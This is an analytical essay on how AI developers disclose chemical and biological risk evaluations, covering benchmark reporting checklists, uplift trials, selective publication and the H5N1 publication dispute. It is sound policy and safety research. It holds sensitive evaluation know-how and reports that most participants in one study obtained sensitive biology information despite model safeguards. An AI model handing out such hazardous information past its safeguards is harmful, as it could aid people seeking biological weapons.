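For each criterion, a report earns partial credit if it contains a stated minimum and full credit if it also contains most of the rest. The checklist measures only reporting, so a badly designed test could score well if it is described thoroughly. Some of the criteria guard against specific errors. For instance, if the safeguards were active during a test, the model may have refused questions it could have answered, and a low score would then reflect its safeguards more than its ability.

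McCaslin and colleagues accept that some of these details could be hazardous. They advise developers to leave hazardous details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. A developer that does this can still get credit for the criterion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed available at the time. At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking.

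Of those 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including 8 in full. This count uses the best mark that any test in any report received on each criterion, and individual tests did much worse. In the o3 report, one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5.

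The companies also left out different details. On a virology test that all three used, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Danger to the public probably does not explain these omissions, since a competitor had published the same kind of detail in each case.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and not with humans, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is flawed on one test, where the experts took a harder version than Gemini did.

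No report even partly met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

The lack of an example question is the hardest of these omissions to defend, because the Forum, to which all three companies belong, puts example questions in the public tier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and described them so briefly that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. One question with the sensitive parts removed would have made this clear, and OpenAI had already published similarly redacted material in a 2024 study. Publishing one question out of 33 would also carry little risk of the test leaking into training data, which developers may worry about.

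A full description of the elicitation methods used to draw out a model's abilities during testing could help someone misuse the model and might also have commercial value. Without that description, readers cannot tell how far a score understates the model's ability. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing as much as is safe and having an outside body confirm that the undisclosed methods followed good practice.

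A developer that never states what would falsify its conclusion can explain away almost any score afterwards. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but neither developer specified in its report which combination of results would have indicated a higher level of risk. A developer could fairly reply that the science is too young for fixed rules and that it must weigh the evidence as a whole. Reed and colleagues ask only for an indicative set of results, which the developer could revise later. Publishing this seems unlikely to help an attacker.

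This small study covered three reports from a single season, and all three scorers had helped write STREAM. As precautions, two of them scored most of the tests independently, and they sent their scores to the companies for comment before finishing. They acknowledge that other people might reasonably score some items differently. Their general impression is that model reports have become more detailed over time.

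### A missing detail in a virology test

All three companies used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts. In each question, the model has to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, often with the help of an image. SecureBio wrote the questions so that the answers would not be on the internet, and expert virologists who could search online averaged only about 22% on questions in their own specialities. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider this test much more informative about real danger than the two other benchmarks that developers used most. The questions in one of those resemble a science quiz, and part of the other requires models to find artificial errors in published procedures, although an attacker could look up the correct version.

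The test format OpenAI used in its o3 report obscured an improvement in virology troubleshooting. The report gave o3 and the earlier model o1 the same score, 59%, on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 got about a quarter more questions right.

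The easier format may have reached its ceiling, and the harder one could reveal a difference that the easier one missed. Suppose, for illustration, that every question has five statements and that a model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole question right with probability *q*⁵, so a score of 35% corresponds to a *q* of about 0.81, and a score of 44% to about 0.85. A pick-one format could easily miss this modest improvement in judging single statements, but it becomes a gap of nine percentage points when all five judgements have to be right. That gap may also make the improvement look larger than it was. In either case, readers need to know the format to judge how much o3 had improved.

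OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the two pairs of scores are not strictly comparable. The report did not explain how the format might affect the result, though OpenAI did provide such an explanation for a different benchmark that it had modified. The explanation would have contained no virology. Leaving it out made the new model look less capable than it was, as did Google's omission of human scores.

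### Hazards, incentives and other explanations

In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological evaluations. They found no published information about such tests from four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies described most of the remaining tests in so little detail that Ho and Berg could do little more than take the results on trust.

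Ho and Berg accept that concern about hazards probably justifies some of this secrecy, but think it unlikely to explain all of it, because model reports often omit important details that look harmless. For example, Anthropic set a danger threshold for one Claude Opus 4 trial as a multiple of a baseline score, but did not state the highest possible score. Other omissions they mention are the kind of elicitation developers used, whether it was enough, and who carried out the red-teaming. Nobody could use the range of possible scores to build a weapon. Disclosing elicitation methods can be hazardous, as the Forum's divided experts recognised, but a rough statement of effort is much less so. Red-teamers may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a developer could still describe their qualifications.

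Self-interest could also explain why developers withhold results. A worrying result can oblige a company to add safeguards, which cost money and may annoy customers, so companies have a motive to test lightly or report little. McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that gave the public misleading evidence about their products, including Volkswagen on diesel emissions and Merck on the heart risks of the painkiller Vioxx. These cases are not evidence that an AI company has done the same, and Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified, although they did not find the published evidence strong.

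Missing details probably matter most when a model scores low on a benchmark of dangerous capabilities. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one, because a model that does badly probably adds little danger, while one that does well might or might not, since the questions leave out so much of what real work involves. But readers can rely on a low score only if they can check that the test was hard enough and that the developer made a serious effort.

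Developers still have a serious case for caution. Outsiders who call a detail harmless are guessing, because they have not seen the results that developers have. Details that look innocent separately might also reveal something hazardous when combined, which is one reason to keep the exact branch of biology vague after an alarming result. McCaslin and colleagues concede that hazards could arise under criteria where they expected none, and they leave room for developers to use their judgement. Reed and colleagues note that several developers share many of the details with government AI institutes, so people outside the company may have seen the evidence even when the public report is thin.

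Haste probably explains some omissions as well. Developers often prepare these reports under commercial deadlines, with several teams contributing, and without a list of what to include, they can easily forget details such as the number of questions in a test. If haste is the cause, a checklist would help with little effort, but it would do little to stop a developer that wanted to hide something.

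Information hazards are a strong reason to withhold threat models, answer keys and detailed elicitation methods, but a weak reason to withhold question counts, answer formats, score ranges, confidence intervals and human comparisons. In spring 2025, developers often left out both kinds of detail.

### Model reports in late 2026

OpenAI's recent reports fill some of these gaps. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists a "multi-select" virology troubleshooting test, so the test's name now includes the detail that mattered so much for o3. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates tests relevant to the company's lower danger threshold, High, from those relevant to its upper one, Critical, and puts merely informative assessments under a third heading. Readers can therefore see which results were supposed to influence the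 decision. To meet STREAM's criterion on falsification, a developer would also have to state which combination of those results would have changed its conclusion.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, one of the tests OpenAI invented itself, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI based the test on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. It kept the data private but disclosed the number of results, their origin and the purpose of the test. The number alone lets readers estimate how precise a score is. If each result counted as one question with a right or wrong answer, and a model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 21 percentage points, so readers should not make much of a small difference between two models.

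Anthropic's reports have also become more specific in some ways. In April 2026 it divided its biological tests of Claude Mythos Preview into expert red-teaming, uplift trials, and automated tests for each of its two danger thresholds. According to a reader's summary, *Section 2*, the model scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the lowest score among the models shown was 40%. According to the same summary, the model's average on a test of biological modelling was better than three quarters of the top American specialists in machine learning for biology, but it did not consistently match the best tenth.

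Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model between the two, though "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because the new model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. This comes close to a falsification condition, since it implies that a model without those weaknesses might cross CB-2. But deciding whether a weakness has gone takes judgement, which is much harder to check than a score.

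Anthropic now decides whether a model has reached the CB-2 threshold largely by human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of the case for a rating below CB-2 depends on red-teaming, in which models failed to give testers good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical guidance with the right degree of confidence. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same report, says testing for the higher threshold has drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", because models keep getting top scores on the formal ones. The commentator accepts that Anthropic's conclusion is probably right, given how high its threshold is.

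This shift makes the problem of withheld details worse. STREAM covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or uplift studies, so a developer could meet all of its criteria and still reveal little about the evidence behind its final decision. Red-teaming results are also harder to publish safely. A developer can report a benchmark score without revealing the questions, but a reader who wants to check that a model lacked strategic judgement would need to see what the experts asked and what the model answered, and in this field those conversations may be hazardous. Model reports may therefore be getting more informative about the tests that matter least to the final decision.

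SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much an outside tester can safely publish, at least for benchmarks. It came out in December, two weeks after the model, and describes which safeguards were active in each version tested, how many times SecureBio ran the virology test, and how the scores compare with those of experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 22%. It got a similar score on an updated version of the test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. The report also includes results from two other biology benchmarks, on which GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models.

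SecureBio also explains that its scores exclude questions the model refused to answer. This matters for the same reason that the answer format did for o3. If a hypothetical model refuses a fifth of the questions and gets 61% of the rest right, it scores 61% if refusals are excluded and 49% if they count as wrong. The first figure describes the model's ability and the second describes what an ordinary user could get out of it, but a reader who saw only the number could easily confuse the two.

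SecureBio works to reduce biological risks, so it has good reason to take information hazards seriously. That it published these details is good evidence that developers could safely publish the corresponding details in their own reports. SecureBio also delivered preliminary findings four days after receiving access on 26 October, so a tight schedule is a weak excuse for leaving out an expert baseline that already exists.

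Anthropic has begun to address redaction explicitly, at least for its risk reports, which are separate from its model reports and cover several models at once. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a section on publication and redactions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to that policy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an earlier risk report that included five passages missing from the public version. Those passages concerned the automation of AI research, not biology, but marking redactions is useful in any field because readers learn that something is missing and can ask who has seen it, which they cannot do when a developer omits a detail without saying so.

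## Uplift results that are published only in part

An uplift study is more useful than a benchmark for estimating risk, but much harder to publish safely. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private.

### Why uplift trials are harder to publish

A benchmark has many separate questions, so its makers can publish one and keep the others private. An uplift trial may have only one task, and describing it in enough detail for readers to judge it may reveal the whole test. When the task is to plan an attack, the marking scheme is especially sensitive because it lists what a complete plan contains and shows which parts earn the most points.

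The trial also produces records of the participants' work. If 20 people spend two days planning an attack, the organisers end up with 20 plans, experts' notes on the flaws in each, and a record of which questions drew useful answers from the model. Outside reviewers could learn a great deal from these records. Rodriguez and colleagues used similar records to re-examine the Active Site trial, but the tasks in that trial were harmless. Few people could safely see the records from a weapons task.

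Even the headline number from an uplift study can be hazardous. Unlike a benchmark score, which describes a model, a finding that untrained people did well with AI gives untrained readers evidence of what they could do themselves.

These trials are also rare, so a withheld one leaves a larger gap than a missing benchmark does. *Human uplift trials*, the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg mention older trials on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.

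### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

The trial in that comparison was one reason Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, which Anthropic did not publish.

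| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk and an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable. Opus 4 fell within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out danger, which was reasonable with groups this small. All the participants, including those who used Opus 4, made critical errors in their plans.

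Ho and Berg noticed that the fivefold threshold is hard to make sense of. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not state the highest possible score, but if it was 100%, no model could have raised the average more than fourfold, and the trial could never have shown a significant additional risk as Anthropic defined it. Anthropic also expressed the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This doesn't help if raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%. Ho and Berg suggest another reading, in which raw uplift is that difference divided by the AI group's score. If *C* is the control group's score and *A* is the AI group's,

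raw uplift = (*A* − *C*)/*A* = 1 − *C*/*A*

When *A* is five times *C*, this comes to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the two versions of the threshold agree. But the score needed to reach it is still 125%.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic first derived the threshold for real attacks. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real attacks, but said it had "adopted a similar uplift threshold" to be conservative. A fivefold increase is a sensible threshold for the chance that an attack succeeds, which may start far below 1%, but marks on a plan cannot rise fivefold when people with a search engine already earn a quarter of them. If this explanation is right, only the lower threshold could have affected the decision.

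Whether Opus 4 stayed below that lower threshold depended heavily on the few people in the control group. If they had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of 2.9, above the acceptable range. Chance could easily produce a change that small, but readers can't work out how uncertain the result was because Anthropic does not define its plus-or-minus figures. If they are standard deviations among about nine people per group, a rough 95% range for Opus 4's uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the lower threshold but not the upper one. If they are standard errors, the range is about 0.8 to 7.6, which includes both thresholds and the possibility that the model made no difference.

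The rubric covers key steps toward a weapon, so Anthropic had good reason to keep it private. Anthropic could have explained the plus-or-minus figures without that danger.

### Trials and exercises in 2026

Anthropic used a clearer threshold in a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026. It asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background to write a full protocol for a difficult, already published piece of virology. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. A model could reach that threshold, and it does not depend on how well the control group does.

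Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for ten using the older Opus 4.5. Every participant had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete the task instead of three, which may be why it did better than the Opus 4.6 group. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet.

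Nobody in the trial wrote a complete protocol, and the best one still had two critical failures. If followed exactly, every protocol written with AI would have failed, so the trial cannot be used to estimate the ratio of success rates that a risk model needs. The protocols did improve with AI, but how much that matters depends on which errors remained and how easily someone could find and fix them. Anthropic published the number of critical failures but not what they were. This omission is easy to defend, because a list of 18 ways the procedure can fail would also show readers what they need to get right.

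In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were consistent with those of earlier models. Anthropic published no scores and described no comparison group, so the trial resembled red-teaming more than a typical uplift study. Ten failures also don't rule out a substantial chance of success. If each person had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in 20.

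By September, Anthropic had added an exercise with a harmless subject. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and asked each team to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Because the task was defensive, Anthropic could describe it openly and explain where the specialists kept a small advantage.

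Anthropic did not publish the teams' scores, and there was no control group because every team had the model. Instead, Anthropic reported that seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without AI. Such opinions are a poor substitute for a control group, since people in the Active Site trial who lacked AI also became more convinced that it would have helped them.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a similar exercise in November. Graders estimated that the participants' work with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, which implies that the model made them roughly seven times as fast. But nobody actually did the work without the model to test that estimate, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for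 feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed it.

Government testers have sometimes withheld the models' names instead. According to Ho and Berg, the UK AI Security Institute did this when it published tests of five language models in May 2024. Leaving out the names avoids directing attackers to the most helpful model, but it also prevents readers from comparing the institute's results with the developers' own. The models were already public, and the Frontier Model Forum's later guidance favours naming public models so that outside security experts can help fix any problem.

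### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by Scale AI and SecureBio, shows how much a team can publish when its tasks are test questions rather than attack plans. The team used eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, switching between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants using AI could consult several models and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

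AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Using 4.16 in a risk model as a ratio of success rates would therefore overstate the effect. Readers can catch this mistake only because the team published both the accuracies and the odds ratio.

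On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI made no clear difference on a long virology task, where the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it scored 58%. The team suspects this was because it gave everyone the most important published paper, so nobody had to search for it. The team also disclosed accidentally omitting a required part of that task's instructions.

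The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. This suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models, and that uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

The team left out operational detail but published group sizes, scores by test and confidence intervals. It acknowledged that the results were an attention hazard, but defended publishing them under a principle it called "informed openness", arguing that concealment would obscure how quickly the risk was changing and hold back safeguards and regulation. This argument is fairly strong, because earlier benchmarks had already shown models outperforming experts. An attacker could have learned from those benchmarks that models contained a lot of virology knowledge, while defenders still needed to find out whether novices could use it.

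Publishing the finding about safeguards is harder to justify. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That might encourage a would-be attacker, although developers and regulators also need to know it. The evidence is also weaker than the abstract suggests, because the body of the paper describes the figure as the share who gave no indication of difficulty, and some of them may have struggled without mentioning it.

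### When the result decides what is published

Under result-dependent disclosure, a team with findings this alarming might have published only a general statement of risk. By contrast, some of the Frontier Model Forum's experts want the most openness when a team claims a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Outsiders most need to check results that suggest a model is safe. A developer that wrongly concludes a model is harmless may release it without protection, whereas one that wrongly concludes it is dangerous will mostly inconvenience its customers. It is also harder to show that an ability is absent than that it is present. A few participants who clearly succeed because of AI can establish that it helps, but if everyone in a trial fails, they may only have had too little time or not known how to use the model. Much of the evidence that companies produce is meant to show that a model is safe.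 Anthropic, for example, distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is below a danger threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it has crossed one, and most of its tests in 2025 were rule-out tests.

The main weakness of this argument is that models improve. An attacker who reads a detailed account of where one model falls short learns what help to look for elsewhere, and the next model may provide it. An invented example shows how far selective publication can also distort the overall record.

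**Illustration 1.** Suppose that ten equally good studies find uplift factors of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2, 2.8, 3.5 and 4.7, and that researchers publish only results below 2. The six published factors average 1.3, while all ten average 2.1. The highest published factor is 1.8, so a reader would not know that one study found 4.7.

If researchers kept applying the same rule, more studies would only make readers more confident in the wrong average. Knowing how many studies were missing would help. A reader who knew that researchers had withheld four results, all of at least 2, could work out that the true average was at least (7.8 + 4 × 2)/10, or about 1.6. The reader would still have no upper limit on the average, which matters more for judging how bad things could be.

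### What silence implies

How much readers can infer from a withheld result depends on how researchers decide what to publish.

**Illustration 2: one missing result.** Suppose that 40% of uplift results are alarming, and that developers publish 20% of the alarming results and 90% of the reassuring ones. Of every 100 results, developers withhold 32 alarming ones (80% of 40) and 6 reassuring ones (10% of 60). If a developer has run a study and published nothing, the chance that its result was alarming is

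32/(32 + 6) = 84%

Of the 62 published results, 54 are reassuring and only 8 (13%) are alarming, compared with 40% of all the results researchers found.

The 84% figure is fragile because it depends on assumptions about several quantities that outsiders do not know. The table shows the results of changing one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Chance that silence hides an alarming result |
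|---|---|
| As in the illustration | 84% |
| Only 10% of results are alarming | 47% |
| Developers publish only 40% of reassuring results | 47% |
| Developers run a study on only half of their models, and readers do not know which | 23% |
| Developers publish 90% of alarming results and 20% of reassuring ones | 8% |

The most important ordinary explanation for silence is that no study took place. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. A model report that contains no uplift trial may therefore not be withholding any results. Readers can draw a stronger conclusion from missing results when they know that a study finished, for instance because its organisers registered it in advance, as Active Site did.

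Reassuring results can also go unpublished, or appear with few details, because they are dull or inconclusive. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) briefly describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people tried basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but the internet group did so well that AI had little room to help. A developer could easily have left out a result like this without having anything alarming to hide.

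If readers begin to treat unpublished results as a sign of significant uplift, some developers may publish a vague summary to avoid suspicion. Others may stop publishing uplift results whatever they find, and readers could then infer nothing from a missing result.

The last row of the table describes the opposite bias, which is also plausible. Alarming results attract more attention from journalists and can help researchers win funding. They may even make a developer look good by suggesting that its model is powerful. If developers published 90% of alarming results and 20% of reassuring ones, 75% of the published results would be alarming, compared with 40% of all results, and most unpublished results would be reassuring.

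The public record does not clearly fit either pattern. Anthropic published scores and thresholds for the Opus 4 trial, which had a worrying result, but described the more reassuring scenario trial of Mythos Preview only in words. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", a warning that contains nothing an attacker could use. Reassuring results have also been published. Active Site released a trial that found little difference, and Anthropic's 2025 essay cites a 2023 experiment in which attack plans written with AI were not significantly different from plans written with only the internet. These examples suggest that alarming conclusions often become public and that the amount of detail published depends more on how dangerous the task is than on the result, though we can't tell from them how many studies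 were never published.

A developer could remove the bias by deciding what to publish before it sees the result. But it would then have to leave out anything that might prove hazardous, and so would publish less about reassuring results than it safely could. As a compromise, it could commit in advance to publishing that the study took place, the number of participants and a broad category of result, and decide about the rest afterwards. Readers could then at least count the alarming results, and the average in the first illustration would no longer depend on studies they had never heard of.

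## Research on pathogen properties that is restricted or not done

An uplift study measures how well people use existing knowledge. Biologists produce new knowledge about what pathogens can do, and some of it would help an attacker with or without a chatbot. Funders and journals have argued for years about which pathogen studies to fund and publish. Developers of AI models for biology now face a similar choice when they decide what data to train on.

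### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on laboratory-modified versions of the virus to *Science* and *Nature*. Their results suggested that H5N1 was more capable of causing a human pandemic than scientists had known. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an outside panel whose advice was not binding, whether the journals should publish the papers.

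In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the papers to explain the possible public health benefits and the teams' safety precautions. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and hold back the data. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members said they had agreed unanimously that full publication would do more harm than good, and they called their advice "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". The warning seemed worth spreading because governments could prepare for a pandemic without knowing how to reproduce the viruses.

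According to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, Fouchier's team disagreed with the recommendation, and the editor of *Nature*, Philip Campbell, stressed how much public health depends on the full details of flu research. The World Health Organization (WHO) worried that countries where the virus circulates would have less reason to send flu samples if the United States kept the results from them. Laboratories in rich countries study these samples, and under an agreement WHO's members had adopted in May 2011, the countries that provide them were supposed to share in the benefits.

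At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of both papers. At the end of March, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The researchers had clarified how dangerous their modified viruses were, and most members no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term. New information from the field suggested that the details could help with surveillance and with decisions about vaccine stockpiles. Members also feared that withholding the details would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters concluded that the data in the revised Fouchier paper could be used directly to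 cause harm. They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance systems at the time were too slow to make much use of the findings, and because the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case the laboratory results would distract people from the changes that mattered.

Board member Ken Berns gave a more practical explanation in *One Study, Two Paths*, an article on the dispute. The board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The December plan had depended on such a channel, and without it the board had to choose between releasing the details to everyone and withholding them from almost everyone.

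The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the original worry was mistaken. The papers and the evidence had both changed, and the compromise that the board preferred had turned out not to exist. Outsiders could not judge how much each factor mattered, because the board had relied partly on unpublished data and a classified briefing. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

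Both sides of the board agreed that there should be a system for sharing sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. They also wanted reviewers to identify potentially sensitive work early in a project. Once a manuscript reaches a journal, the authors, their colleagues and the referees all know the result, so withholding it requires the cooperation of all of them.

### US rules from 2012 to 2026

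The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and the country has since adopted several.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Voluntary pause | Flu researchers stop some H5N1 experiments, at first for 60 days but in the end for a year |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops paying for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
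| December 2017 | Health department framework | The department lifts its pause and reviews risky proposals above the level of the funding agency |
| May 2024 | New government-wide policy | One set of rules covers both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | Agencies suspend potentially dangerous projects while the White House writes new rules |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans federal funding for a broad class of experiments |

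Much of the argument has been about the term "gain-of-function". Broadly, it covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, which includes much harmless biology. In politics it usually means making a pathogen more dangerous. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces a 2021 Senate shouting match to this ambiguity. Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, whereas Fauci meant research that NIH had judged to need special review.

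The 2014 pause followed a series of safety lapses at government laboratories, including the discovery of forgotten vials of smallpox. None of the lapses involved the kind of research that the government then paused, but they made it harder to trust assurances about safety. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, wanted such research curtailed until there was a quantitative and objective risk assessment. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its results were too unpredictable for an accurate comparison of risks and benefits. The results probably are that unpredictable, but this doesn't help the group's case much, because nobody can show that the benefits outweigh the risks without estimating the benefits.

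Under the framework that ended the pause, reviewers were to consider whether the pathogen a team planned to create was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never arise outside the laboratory, studying it creates a danger and offers almost no protection. Only four projects went through this review in seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky parts of another, and refused the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might fall under the framework. Either many respondents misunderstood what the framework covered, or most of this research was not being reviewed.

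The 2024 policy required that a project's benefits justify its pandemic risk, but Epstein criticises it for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. The policy also came with recommendations on overseeing computational models that could help someone design a dangerous agent. It had barely taken effect when President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The White House missed the 120-day deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that there was no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out almost a year late.

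The version that the United States Government (2026) issued in July prohibits federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. If other work might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review the proposal and make sure that the work won't. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

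The policy's definition of serious harm to society can include an information hazard. In principle, a project could therefore lose its funding because of what readers would learn from it, even if nothing could escape from the laboratory. Earlier US rules on dual-use research also covered results that someone might misuse, but they usually led to a plan for managing the risk, with refusal as a last resort.

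The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make an agent that a model has designed. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, rather than restrict computational work, the White House will convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology.

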